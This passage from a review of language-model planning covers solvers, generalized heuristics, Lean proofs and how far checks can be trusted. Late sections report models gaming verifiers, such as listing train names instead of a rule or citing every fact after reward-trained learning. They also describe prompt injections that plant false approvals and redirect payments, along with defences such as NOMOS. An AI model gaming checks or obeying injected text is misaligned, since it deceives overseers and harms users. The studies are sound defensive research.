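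Such plans tend to look strange, and LLMFP's comment on the result is meant to catch them. A false unsat is harder to notice because, to a user, it would look exactly like a proof that no plan exists. In a warehouse task, a robot had to start at station 0, visit n stations and return. In four of 25 cases, the model's code created only n variables but also required the first and last of them to be station 0. These constraints contradicted the tasks the robot had to do at those stations, so the solver found no plan for a problem that had one.

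LLMFP's self-assessment sometimes gave the wrong cause for such failures. In the task with robots and balls, a coding error kept the solver from finding a plan. The self-assessment attributed the failure to too few steps, so the model added a second loop inside the existing one, and the program then ran forever. For problems with actions, a proof that no plan exists also needs a proven upper limit on the plan's length. The trip needs no such limit because it has only four combinations of flight and hotel.

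### Translating only the request

A translator makes fewer of these errors if it has less to write. *CRAFT* (Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026) plans road trips, such as a drive in an electric car with 10% battery that must stop at a park and then at a Thai restaurant. A fixed search program finds the route, and the language model writes only four functions for it, which set up the starting state, update it along each road, compare two states and recognize a finished route. The system answered up to 93% of the requests in the main test correctly, compared with at most 42% for the strongest baseline. Elmahallawy and Eldawy didn't use Travel Planner because it takes travel times from a table, so a system can score perfectly without computing a route.

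*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies trip plans that fail after the traveller has accepted them. People wrote the Z3 model once. For each case, a single call to a language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and Z3 then replans the trip without the cancelled flight, full hotel or closed attraction.

The researchers compared this with two other methods. IPyHOPPER, which uses no language model, breaks the accepted trip into a hierarchy of tasks and replaces the part that failed. If that doesn't work, it replaces a larger part, one level up. The other method has a language model edit the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

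Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 have a solution. The other 125 have none because the traveller insists on a hotel that is no longer available, so the correct response is to refuse. The last column gives the share of the original bookings and activities that stayed the same in successful repairs only.

| Method | All cases correct | Solvable cases repaired | Correct refusals | Itinerary kept |
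|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 65% |
| Z3 with Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 65% |
| Z3 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68.0% | 65% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 93% |
| Direct editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 92% |

The best solver configuration and IPyHOPPER differ by one case in 500, but the solver changed 6.6 items per trip on average and IPyHOPPER changed one. This is because the Z3 model doesn't refer to the accepted itinerary, so any valid trip is as good as any other. The remedy would be to add a preference for fewer changes. If P is the accepted trip and d(P, X) is the number of changes needed to turn P into X, the solver should choose the feasible X with the smallest d(P, X). Z3 supports this kind of optimization, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this version.

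In 200 further cases, all of them solvable, two or three things went wrong at once. Z3 with Gemini repaired 93.0% of these cases and IPyHOPPER repaired 89.0%. IPyHOPPER's rate was lower partly because it ran out of time in 12 cases. Successful repairs kept 57% of the itinerary with Z3 and 87% with IPyHOPPER.

The same Z3 model correctly rejected every unsolvable request when Gemini supplied the requirements, but only 68% of them when DeepSeek did. The difference must come from the one call that translates the request, which DeepSeek and Qwen ran with their reasoning mode off. If that call drops the requirement for a particular hotel, Z3 finds a room elsewhere and returns a complete itinerary for a request that has no solution.

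Yuan and colleagues don't break down the 40 wrong responses, and some may have been unreadable output, which also counts as a failure. But unreadable output should be about as common when a solution exists, and DeepSeek failed in only 10% of solvable cases, compared with 32% of impossible ones. The editing method, using the same model, refused all 125 impossible requests, so the model could also recognize the conflict when it read the request itself.

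A dropped constraint often does no harm when a request can be met, because the solver's plan may satisfy it by luck. When the request can't be met, the dropped constraint may be the one that makes it impossible. A success rate measured only on solvable requests, as on Travel Planner, is therefore weak evidence of whether a system will refuse impossible ones. Even the perfect scores here cover only one type of conflict. The solver program also tries at most 25 combinations of options per case, so stopping at that limit doesn't prove that the trip is impossible.

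### Choosing between translating and proposing

| | Model translates, solver searches | Model proposes, solver checks |
|---|---|---|
| Needed before the first plan | Every constraint and all the data | Enough rules to judge one plan |
| Effect of a missing constraint | The solver may exploit it at once | A bad plan passes only if the model proposes one |
| Effect of a contradictory constraint | A false report that no plan exists | Every plan fails, or every plan passes |
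| Request that can't be met | A proof, a core and possible relaxations | A used-up budget of rounds |
| Work for the solver | Searching all combinations | Testing one plan |

Translating is the better choice when the options are in a database, the rules are of a few known kinds, and the user needs the cheapest plan or a definite answer that no plan exists. Trip booking, staff rotas and supply chains fit this description. Translation works best when people write and test the formal model in advance, so that the language model only has to extract the details of each request.

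Having the model propose plans is better when some of the rules can't be written as constraints, such as rules that exist only in a simulator or in a reviewer's judgment. It is also better when the solver's search is too slow. Z3 needed an average of 38 seconds for a Travel Planner request, but some of LLMFP's staff rotas took longer than a 15-minute limit to solve. And if the rules are likely to have gaps, a model that proposes ordinary plans is less likely than a solver that searches everything to return a plan that a missing rule would have forbidden.

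The two designs can also check each other. A simulator written separately from the constraints would reject a plan that makes coffee from no beans. When the solver reports that no plan exists, the system can have the language model propose one anyway and check which constraint it breaks. If the user sees nothing wrong with the proposed plan, the constraint is probably a mistranslation, and the user shouldn't have to give up any requirements.

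## Having the model write one program for a whole planning domain

Proposing a plan or translating a request takes at least one call to a language model per problem. If many problems come from the same domain, the model can instead write one program that handles them all, so new problems need no further calls. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) note in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* that when a model plans each problem using feedback, the number of calls grows at least in proportion to the plan's length. One earlier study that used this approach had a budget of $150 per domain and could afford only some of the benchmarks from a planning competition.

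The loop now checks the program instead of each plan. As in the original CEGIS, the program has to work for all inputs, which here means every problem in the domain, including ones far larger than any in the tests. The program can be a heuristic that guides a search, a set of rules for choosing the next action, or a function that returns a complete plan.

### Heuristics that never get stuck

A heuristic function h gives each state a number that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. The simplest way to use one is hill climbing. The planner looks at every state it can reach with one action, moves to one with a lower value than the current state, and repeats. This takes very little memory, but the planner gets stuck if no action lowers the value before it reaches the goal. Greedy best-first search avoids this by keeping a list of the states it has found and always continuing from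 the one with the lowest value. It can back out of a bad path, but it may have to examine an enormous number of states.

Hill climbing never needs to back out if the heuristic is *direct*. Let W be the set of solvable states that the planner can reach from the starting state by actions that each lower h, without passing through a goal. The heuristic is direct if every non-goal state s in W meets two conditions:

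1. At least one action leads from s to a state s′ with h(s′) < h(s).
2. Every such s′ is either a goal state or in W, so no action that lowers h makes the goal unreachable.

If the problem is solvable, hill climbing starts in W. The first condition guarantees that it always has a next move, and the second guarantees that this move leads to a goal or to another state in W. The value falls with every move, so no state repeats. Since there are finitely many states, the planner must eventually stop, and it can stop only at a goal.

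*Novelty vs. Potential Heuristics* (Dold and Helmert, 2024) introduced this property under a longer name and compared it to a river. If h is the height of the land, water poured onto the starting state must flow to a goal without collecting in a hollow. An older property required this of water poured onto any solvable state. The direct property is easier to satisfy because it allows hollows that water from the starting state never reaches.

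The exact number of actions remaining is a direct heuristic for any solvable problem. Finding a direct heuristic for a single problem is as hard as solving it, so the effort is worthwhile only if the same heuristic works for many problems.

### Searching for a state where the heuristic fails

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics in Python and correct them until they were direct on a set of training problems. The checker runs a depth-first search on each problem. At every non-goal state, it computes the heuristic's value for each successor, meaning each state one action away. If no successor has a lower value than the current state, the check fails. Otherwise the search continues through every successor with a lower value, because hill climbing might choose any of them.

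The counterexample consists of the state where the search got stuck, its value, and every successor with its value. If no actions are possible in that state, the feedback instead gives the values of that state and the one before it, and suggests raising the dead end's value so that hill climbing doesn't go there.

The first prompt asks for a heuristic without mentioning the direct property. After a failure, the repair prompt defines the property and includes:

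- the domain model and the problem on which the heuristic failed
- the counterexample
- all the earlier heuristics with their counterexamples
- a checklist of practical points, such as importing every module the code uses

A printed prompt for the blocks domain shows how one run progressed. The first heuristic was direct on five training problems and failed on the sixth. The next three passed 16, 17 and 73 problems before failing. On problem 74, which has 22 blocks, the fourth heuristic gave the stuck state a value of 38 and all 13 of its successors 39. No run on this domain used more than five heuristics, so the fifth must have passed all 99 problems.

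A heuristic can't pass by fixing the latest failure and bringing back an old one, because it has to pass the whole training set.

### A repair in the blocks domain

Suppose b1 is on b2 and b3 is on b4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks, so that b1 is on b4 and b3 is on b2. The model's first heuristic counts two actions for each misplaced block and subtracts one if the hand holds a block. It also adds two when a block's destination isn't ready, but it applies this rule inconsistently. A misplaced destination always counts as not ready, while a destination covered by another block counts as not ready only when the hand holds a block.

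At the start, b1 and b3 are misplaced, and their destinations b4 and b2 are in the right places. The heuristic therefore gives 2 × 2 = 4. The only possible actions are unstacking b3 and unstacking b1. If the hand takes b3, its destination b2 is still covered by b1, so the value becomes 2 × 2 − 1 + 2 = 5. Unstacking b1 also gives 5. Both actions are sensible but raise the value, so hill climbing gets stuck at the starting state.

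| State | Shortest plan from here | First heuristic | Repaired heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 actions | 4 | 6 |
| After unstacking b3 or b1 | 5 actions | 5 | 5 |

The repaired heuristic records which misplaced blocks are in each other's way. Here b1 covers b3's destination and b3 covers b1's. The heuristic adds two for this cycle, even when the hand is empty. This raises the starting value from 4 to 6, so both actions now lower the value. The new values are also exact, since one of the blocks has to go on the table first and the shortest plan takes six actions.

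The values 4, 5 and 5 show the problem with the heuristic, which accounts for the obstruction only after the hand has picked up a block. If the model were given only the fact that the planner had run out of time, it would have to work out where the search got stuck.

### Results on 900 larger problems

Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp tested their method on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition, each with 90 test problems, most of them much larger than the training problems. They mainly compared it with an earlier method that has the model write 25 heuristics independently and keeps the one that solves the most training problems. Both methods used the same model.

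The repair loop needed an average of 3.4 heuristics per run. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, needed the most, with an average of nine, followed by Floortile, where robots paint tiles that they then can't cross, with about eight. The saving in tokens is probably proportionally smaller than the reduction from 25 heuristics to 3.4, because each repair prompt includes the code of every earlier attempt.

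Checking the candidates took an average of 10.75 minutes per domain, compared with a reported 206.25 CPU-hours for the earlier method. The 206.25 figure appears to be a maximum rather than a measurement, since it equals 25 heuristics × 99 problems × 5 minutes. The loop still needs much less computation because it stops at the first counterexample and runs for at most 30 seconds on each problem.

The next table shows how many of the 900 test problems each heuristic solved within five minutes per problem. FF is a standard heuristic that involves no language model.

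| Heuristic | Greedy best-first search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 independent attempts | 573 | 430 |
| Repair loop with a score | 573 | 412 |
| Repair loop with counterexamples | not reported | 623 |

In the version with a score, the model received feedback on which training problem the planner had failed to solve in time and how many states the planner had examined. This version solved 412 problems with hill climbing, compared with 623 for the version with counterexamples. But the model was prompted to write heuristics that work well with greedy best-first search, and with that search its heuristics solved 573 problems. The practical advantage of the full method is therefore about 50 problems rather than 211. The two versions also differ in both the feedback and the property the model has to aim for, so comparing them can't show how much the counterexamples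 contributed by themselves.

The full method wasn't the best in every domain. In the blocks domain, the best of 25 attempts solved all 90 problems with hill climbing, while the repaired heuristics averaged 77. In Miconic, where a lift carries passengers between floors, the repaired heuristics solved all 90 in every run, while the best of 25 attempts solved seven.

### What passing the training problems shows

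The check covers only the training problems, and a heuristic also passes a problem if the search times out after 30 seconds without finding a counterexample. Even a modestly sized problem can have exponentially many paths along which h keeps falling, so the search often can't explore them all.

The test results suggest that the property usually carried over to larger problems. About 830 of the 2,700 test runs failed. Only one of these, in Floortile, failed because hill climbing got stuck, and the others ran out of time. But this is weaker evidence than the training check, because each test run followed only one path and the runs that timed out might have got stuck later.

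A faulty heuristic can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner takes only legal actions and stops only at a goal. At worst, the planner finds no plan, so only its completeness is uncertain.

Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, check their training problems more thoroughly. Their model, ChatGPT 5.5, writes rules for choosing actions. In a domain where one truck delivers packages on a grid, four rules are enough:

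1. If the truck carries a package and is at its destination, deliver it.
2. If it carries a package but isn't at the destination, move closer to the destination.
3. If it is empty and there is an undelivered package here, pick it up.
4. If it is empty and there is none here, move closer to an undelivered package.

The rules don't mention particular packages or the size of the grid, so they apply to any problem in the domain. They may allow more than one action in a state, for example when two neighbouring squares are equally close to the destination. The checker explores every allowed choice and accepts the rules only if every choice leads to the goal. A counterexample is either a non-goal state where the rules allow no action or a cycle that the truck could follow forever. Cycles can't occur in hill climbing because h falls at every step.

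When the rules need to distinguish states that they currently treat alike, another tool lists simple properties on which those states differ. The model rarely used these properties directly. It mostly used the list to identify what kind of distinction was missing, then wrote a more complex property of its own.

Drexler and colleagues ran the loop on 15 domains, and the table shows five of them. The training columns come from the exhaustive check, and the validation and test columns come from following the rules once on larger problems.

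| Domain | Rounds | Training problems proved | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Logistics | 9 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Barman | 69 | 98 of 98 | 77 of 77 | 100 of 100 |
| Floortile | 329 | 97 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Driverlog | 8 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

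Across all domains, the rules solved 1,370 of 1,410 test problems, compared with 1,207 for the better of two leading conventional planners. Every failure was in Driverlog, where drivers, trucks and packages all have to reach their own destinations. The rule language can express the distance from a group of drivers to a group of destinations, but not which driver belongs at which destination. If two drivers are at each other's destinations, that distance is zero, so the problem looks solved. This flaw did not appear in a hundred exhaustive checks or a hundred larger validation problems, only in the test set.

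The opposite happened in Floortile, where the loop never proved three of the training problems but the rules solved every test problem. Passing the training check was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on larger problems.

### Proving that a program solves every problem

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, by Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), replaces the sample of problems with a proof in Lean. The model writes a function called `solve`, which takes a starting state s and a goal g and returns a plan. It then has to prove this statement:

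for all s and g: if s and g are valid, then every action of solve(s, g) is possible in turn, and the plan ends in a state that satisfies g

In Spanner, one of the domains, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way, and has to tighten all the nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once, so the strategy is to pick up every spanner and use a different one for each nut. There are infinitely many such problems, since the path can have any length and there can be any number of nuts, so testing can't settle whether the strategy always works. The proof covers all of them, for example by using induction to show that a claim still holds when the path gets one step longer.

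The user has to define which problems are valid. For Spanner, the path can't contain a loop, all the nuts must be loose at the start, and there must be at least as many spanners as nuts. Without the last condition, no program could solve every valid problem, because two spanners can't tighten three nuts. The guarantee depends on the user writing suitable conditions.

The work is divided as follows:

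| Who or what | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The user | The PDDL domain model, the conditions for a valid problem, and facts that stay true in every reachable state, such as that each nut is either loose or tight |
| A fixed converter | The Lean version of the domain, and simple lemmas about what each action changes |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | The function `solve`, a proof that actions preserve the listed facts, and the main proof |
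| Lean | The check of every proof |

The model is given a strategy in pseudocode, which a language model wrote in the group's earlier work and the researchers checked and revised where necessary. Before attempting the proof, the system runs `solve` on six small problems and checks the plans with the validator VAL. This catches ordinary bugs with little effort, and GPT-5.6-Sol passed in all 13 domains with at most one correction.

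The proofs were much harder. The model first tried to write each one in a single piece, with Lean's error messages as feedback, and succeeded in seven domains. For the other six, it returned a message that a complete proof was too complex to write at once. The researchers then had it outline smaller claims and prove them one at a time, so that an error in one claim didn't undo the work on the others. This produced proofs for five more domains.

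| Domain | Model responses for `solve` | Model responses for the proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1 | 3 | 9 minutes |
| Satellite | 1 | 4 | 27 minutes |
| Miconic | 1 | 11 | 25 minutes |
| Blocksworld | 2 | 24 | 30 minutes |
| Spanner | 1 | 36 | 49 minutes |
| Rovers | 1 | 45 | 54 minutes |
| Transport | 1 | No proof | – |

These times don't include the human work of writing the conditions and checking the strategies. The choice of domains also favoured success. The researchers left out one domain because language models have trouble finding any general strategy for it, and two others because it isn't easy to specify which of their problems are solvable. For all the tested domains except Rovers, people had already proved by hand that the earlier Python programs were complete.

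A program without a proof may still be correct. The Transport program solved every easy and medium problem in the competition's test set, but nobody knows whether it would fail on a larger problem. The same was true of the Driverlog program before its final test.

The system must also guard against proofs that Lean accepts but that don't establish the intended result. A model could change the statement it is supposed to prove, redefine the notation so that the statement means something easier to prove, or add the conclusion as an axiom. The researchers reject any code that changes how Lean reads later code and require the final theorem to match theirs exactly. They allow only Lean's standard axioms and recheck the finished file from scratch with a separate checker.

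For a user who already checks every plan with VAL, the proof adds only a guarantee of completeness. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) get soundness without an external verifier by having models write Python programs that are sound by construction for a given PDDL domain. They also found that models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the names in the domain. The same kind of renaming had made GPT-4 fail when it tried to plan directly.

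### Proving that the plans are as short as possible

A complete program can still produce wasteful plans. The Spanner strategy picks up every spanner on the path, even if there are ten spanners and only two nuts. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to guarantee the shortest plan. The model writes a heuristic and a Lean proof that the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the number of actions left. When A*, a standard search method, finds a plan using an admissible heuristic, no shorter plan exists.

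The model proves two simpler facts that together imply admissibility. The first is that h is 0 at every goal state. The second is that no action lowers h by more than 1:

h(s) ≤ 1 + h(s′)

If an admissible heuristic gives a state a value of 7, any plan from there needs at least seven actions to bring the value down to 0. Directness instead requires that some action always lowers h, by any amount. Hill climbing can therefore get stuck when a heuristic is admissible but not direct. A* can cope with this because it keeps track of other paths.

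For Miconic, the model's heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R the number in the lift, and F the number of other floors the lift has to visit. A waiting passenger needs two actions, to get in and to get out, and a passenger in the lift needs one. Each floor counts once, however many people need it. Suppose the lift is empty at floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and another from floor 3 to floor 2. Then h is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan takes seven actions, because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice. The estimate is one too low, which is allowed.

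GPT-5.6 Sol produced heuristics with accepted proofs for all 13 domains in the experiment. On the same 900 competition problems, LeanPlan found shortest plans for 281, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading conventional planner. LeanPlan also solved 67 of 270 problems from three new domains that the model can't have seen in training, while Scorpion solved 51. These numbers aren't comparable with the 623 problems solved by hill climbing, because finding a shortest plan is much harder than finding any plan.

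LeanPlan also differs in having the model write the conditions for a valid problem. The model chooses whatever assumptions its proof needs, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it, and writes them as a program. All the training problems must satisfy these assumptions. The planner runs the same program on each new problem and doesn't use the heuristic if an assumption fails, so it never relies on the proof for a problem the proof doesn't cover.

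These checks found a mistake in the competition's data. In one Floortile training problem, a robot started on a tile that the file also listed as clear, so another robot could have moved onto it. Pereira and colleagues reported the error, and the organizers have corrected it.

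## What an accepted plan is guaranteed to satisfy

The guarantee for a single accepted plan, like LeanPlan's proofs, depends on assumptions. If the parser, specification and checker are correct, and the world behaves as the domain model describes, carrying out the plan satisfies the specification.

### Proof of the guarantee

Let a₁, …, aₙ be the actions of the accepted plan and s₀ the starting state in the specification. For each action aₜ, the checker confirms that its preconditions hold in sₜ₋₁ and uses the domain model to compute the next state, sₜ. It accepts the plan only if all these tests succeed and the goal holds in sₙ. The proof needs two assumptions about the world:

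1. The state s₀ correctly describes the world when the plan starts.
2. Whenever a state correctly describes the world and an action's preconditions hold in it, the action works, and the state that the domain model predicts correctly describes the world afterwards.

The state s₀ is correct by assumption 1. If sₜ₋₁ is correct, then the action aₜ works and sₜ is correct by assumption 2. Repeating this step from t = 1 to t = n shows that every action works and that sₙ is correct, so the goal really holds at the end. If the plan can run in several ways, the argument applies to each run, as long as the checker covered them all.

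A similar induction shows that translating between formal notations preserves a plan's validity. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, converting a PDDL state to Lean and then applying an action gives the same result as applying the action and then converting. Since this holds for each action, it holds for a plan of any length, so a plan that is correct in Lean is also correct in PDDL.

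The system has to trust every part whose failure could make it accept a bad plan or carry out a different one:

| Trusted part | What it has to do | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Pass on the actions that will later run | It reads b5 as b3, and the robot follows the original text |
| Domain model | State the real preconditions and effects | Pick-up doesn't require an empty hand |
| Starting state | Describe the world at the start | Every block in a tower counts as clear |
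| Goal and further rules | Express what the user asked for | A dinner party on Wednesday may take place on Thursday |
| Encoder | Give the solver a formula with the same meaning | It leaves out the frame axioms |
| Solver or validator | Return correct verdicts | A bug produces a false unsat |
| Surrounding program | Respond correctly to each verdict | It treats "unknown" as acceptance |
| Executor | Run the accepted actions in order | It skips a step |
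| World | Change only as the domain model describes | Somebody moves a block |

A language model has to be trusted if it writes part of the specification, but not if it only proposes plans. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns the rules of a policy into code that checks an agent's actions, and adds a Lean proof that the code matches a formal specification. The proof removes the need to trust the checking code, but the specification still has to be trusted because the model wrote that too.

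### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The guarantee covers only the plans a system returns, so even a system that never returned one would meet it. When Gundawar and colleagues ran GPT-4o with a bank of critics, every itinerary the system returned had passed all the critics, but about three quarters of the Travel Planner requests ended without an itinerary.

An accepted plan can also be longer than necessary or violate requirements that nobody stated. The checker accepted a twelve-step plan for the six blocks although ten steps are enough, and it would also accept a plan that first picks up b5 and puts it down a hundred times. Users who care about length have to add a limit or ask for the shortest plan. Similarly, if b3 is made of glass but nobody mentioned it, an accepted plan may still stack b5 on it.

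The guarantee also depends on the model's job:

| What the model does | What holds for a returned plan | What follows if there is no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes plans | It satisfies the specification | Nothing |
| Translates the request for a solver | It satisfies the translation | After unsat, no plan of the lengths searched satisfies the translation |
| Writes a program that passed tests | It satisfies the specification if a validator also checks it | Nothing |
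| Writes a program with a proof of completeness | It satisfies the specification | The problem lies outside the conditions that the proof assumes |

### When wrong plans can pass the check

Some checks let wrong plans through, for example because a language model does the checking or the specification omits a rule. To measure the effect, call a plan right if it is what the user wanted. Let p be the chance that a proposed plan is right and f the chance that a wrong one passes, and assume that right plans always pass.

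Out of N proposals, about pN are right, and all of these pass. The other (1 − p)N are wrong, and a fraction f of them pass. The share of accepted plans that are right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Proposals that are right | Accepted plans that are right, f = 5% | Accepted plans that are right, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 93% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 4% | 45% | 81% |

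The reliability of accepted plans depends on both the checker's error rate and the model's success rate. With one answer per problem, GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems and 4% of the problems in Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised version. If a checker passed 5% of wrong plans, the plans it accepted would be fairly reliable in Blocksworld but wrong more often than right in Mystery Blocksworld.

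*Odds Law* (2026) states the same result in odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is right by the chance that a right plan passes divided by the chance that a wrong plan passes. Here the factor is 1/0.05 = 20, so odds of 2 to 3 become 40 to 3, and odds of 1 to 24 become 20 to 24.

More attempts don't raise this share. Let a be the chance that a proposal is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), N independent attempts produce a right answer with probability

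(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

This rises with N but never exceeds a/s, the share of accepted plans that are right. With p = 4% and f = 5%, the outcomes are:

| Attempts | Right plan accepted | Wrong plan accepted | No plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| 25 | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| 100 | 45% | 55% | Under 1% |

With a sound checker, 25 attempts would produce a correct plan 64% of the time and no plan 36% of the time. The imperfect checker almost always accepts a plan, but about half of the plans it accepts are wrong.

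Plans accepted late in the loop are less likely to be right than plans accepted early. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the chance p that a proposed plan is right is 40% for half the requests and 4% for the other half, and the chance f that a wrong plan is accepted is 5% for both. Of the plans accepted in the first round, 85% are right. By the tenth round, nearly all the easy requests have left the loop, and only 49% of newly accepted plans are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a similar effect in training data, where heavy sampling on hard problems gives false solutions more chances to pass the verifier.

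### Why retries find gaps in the specification

The formula assigns every wrong plan the same chance of passing. But if the specification has a gap, a plan that uses the gap passes every time, and feedback can steer the model towards such a plan.

In the earlier example of the $500 trip, the faulty specification rules out the suburban hotel but doesn't require a hotel. If the model proposes the direct flight and the central hotel, the checker reports that the trip is $120 over budget. The only trip that passes is the direct flight with no hotel, so the loop either accepts that trip, which leaves the traveller without a place to sleep, or ends without a plan.

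*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documented models passing a formal check without doing the task. The models received logical facts about trains and their cars, with labels showing which trains go east. They had to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker ran each answer as a logic program and tested whether it gave the right label to every train.

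Some answers contained no rule. GPT-5-mini listed the eastbound trains by name, which gives every label correctly. GPT-5 once wrote something that looked like a rule but only listed individual cars. Helff and colleagues detected such answers by renaming the trains and cars and running the same answer again, since a list of names stops working after the renaming but a rule about, say, red cars still works.

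GPT-5-mini gave 0 such answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, the models gave 40 on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none. The models that gave such answers had been trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and a controlled experiment supports this explanation. Researchers trained one copy of a model with the original check and another with the renaming check, and only the copy trained with the original check learned to exploit the gap. The evidence comes from a single kind of puzzle, but the mechanism would apply to any checker that tests less than the task requires.

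Training a model against a check favors outputs that pass the check, as a retry loop does, but over many more attempts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to explain why an access policy allows or blocks an action. One check rewarded explanations that cited enough facts to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The models learned to cite nearly everything. Their score on that check reached 0.94, while their score on an exact check fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

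Arunkumar and colleagues also measured the effect of deleting a single rule from a policy. Between 2.3% and 10.1% of the policy's decisions changed across all 124,416 possible situations, depending on the rule deleted. Finished systems have gaps of this kind too. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification.

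A model that can edit the specification can change it so that the solver accepts a plan that doesn't meet the original requirements. The validation script in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) therefore checks for attempts to bypass the proof checker, such as changing the goals. A planning loop can prevent this by taking only the list of actions from the model and loading the specification from a file the model can't edit.

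### Solver bugs and proof certificates

Solvers are large programs, and a bug in one can produce a wrong verdict. A certificate is evidence for the verdict. A much smaller program can check the certificate, which reduces the need to trust the solver.

When the checker tests whether a plan can succeed, it accepts the plan if the solver returns sat. The solver's variable assignment is then the certificate, and a short program can confirm that it satisfies every clause. For a fixed plan, replaying the actions in a separate validator is even better because it also catches encoding mistakes. If the solver wrongly returns unsat, the loop only rejects a good plan.

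A checker that searches for ways a plan can fail accepts the plan when the solver returns unsat, so a false unsat lets a bad plan through. A certificate for unsat has to be a derivation of a contradiction, like the chain of unit propagations that refuted the flawed blocks plan, because no single assignment can show that a formula has no solution. Many SAT solvers can write out such a derivation as they run, and an independent program can check it step by step. SMT certificates are more complicated because they also need rules for arithmetic and other data. In both cases the certificate covers only the formula, so checking it won't reveal an encoding mistake.

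Planning researchers have built similar tools for plans. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* lists a plan validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. It also lists certificates by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) that show a planning problem has no solution. Later work extended these certificates to show that a plan is optimal.

Even a checker with a small trusted core can fail because of the software around it. Lean checks finished proofs with a small program called the kernel. Before version 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked in the normal way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The Lean community has since released a stricter program for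 judging proofs.

Faulty specifications were much more common in the same audit. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 formal problem statements and found 398 mechanically proven defects, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. Some statements appear in several versions of a benchmark, so the number of distinct defects is smaller.

A notation can also have rules that its users don't expect. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If a travel rule requires "budget minus cost" to be at least 0 and both are natural numbers, the rule accepts every trip, even one that costs 620 on a budget of 500. No certificate would reveal the problem, because Lean is working as designed. Writing the rule as "cost is at most budget" avoids it.

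### Facts that an attacker can write

Many agents read emails, files and web pages while they plan. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions or false claims in that text. If the system copies a false claim such as "the user has approved this transfer" into the starting state, the checker will correctly verify a plan against it. The attacker can do even more damage by adding a rule.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) addresses this by restricting where facts come from. Its system compiles a written policy into rules and, without a solver, checks each tool call against them before the call runs. It records facts only from actual tool results and the user's messages, so the agent's claims have no effect, including any it picked up from an attacker's text. Each approval expires after one use, so a second transfer needs a new approval.

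When a fact is missing, the wording of a rule can determine whether an action is allowed. A rule that allows a transfer only if the user has approved it blocks the transfer when there is no record of approval, but a rule that forbids transfers to accounts marked as suspicious lets one through when the mark is missing. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer to write approval and authorization rules as requirements rather than prohibitions.

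The system was tested on simulated banking tasks in which attackers tried to redirect payments, and was compared with Progent, which has a language model write new rules for each user request.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules from the user's request | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, rules from the written policy | 0.0% | 70.8% |

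Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests to pay a bill. Neither request named the recipient's account, so rules based on the request couldn't restrict which account was paid. The compiled NOMOS rule allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. This rule stopped the attacks, but it also blocked a legitimate payment whose account number appeared only in the bill, because the system couldn't distinguish that number from one planted by an attacker. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference in how many the two systems completed could be due to chance.

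The 0.0% means no money reached the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still made the injected payment, but to someone the user had paid before. The policy permits this, so the system correctly allowed it.

### States that change after the check

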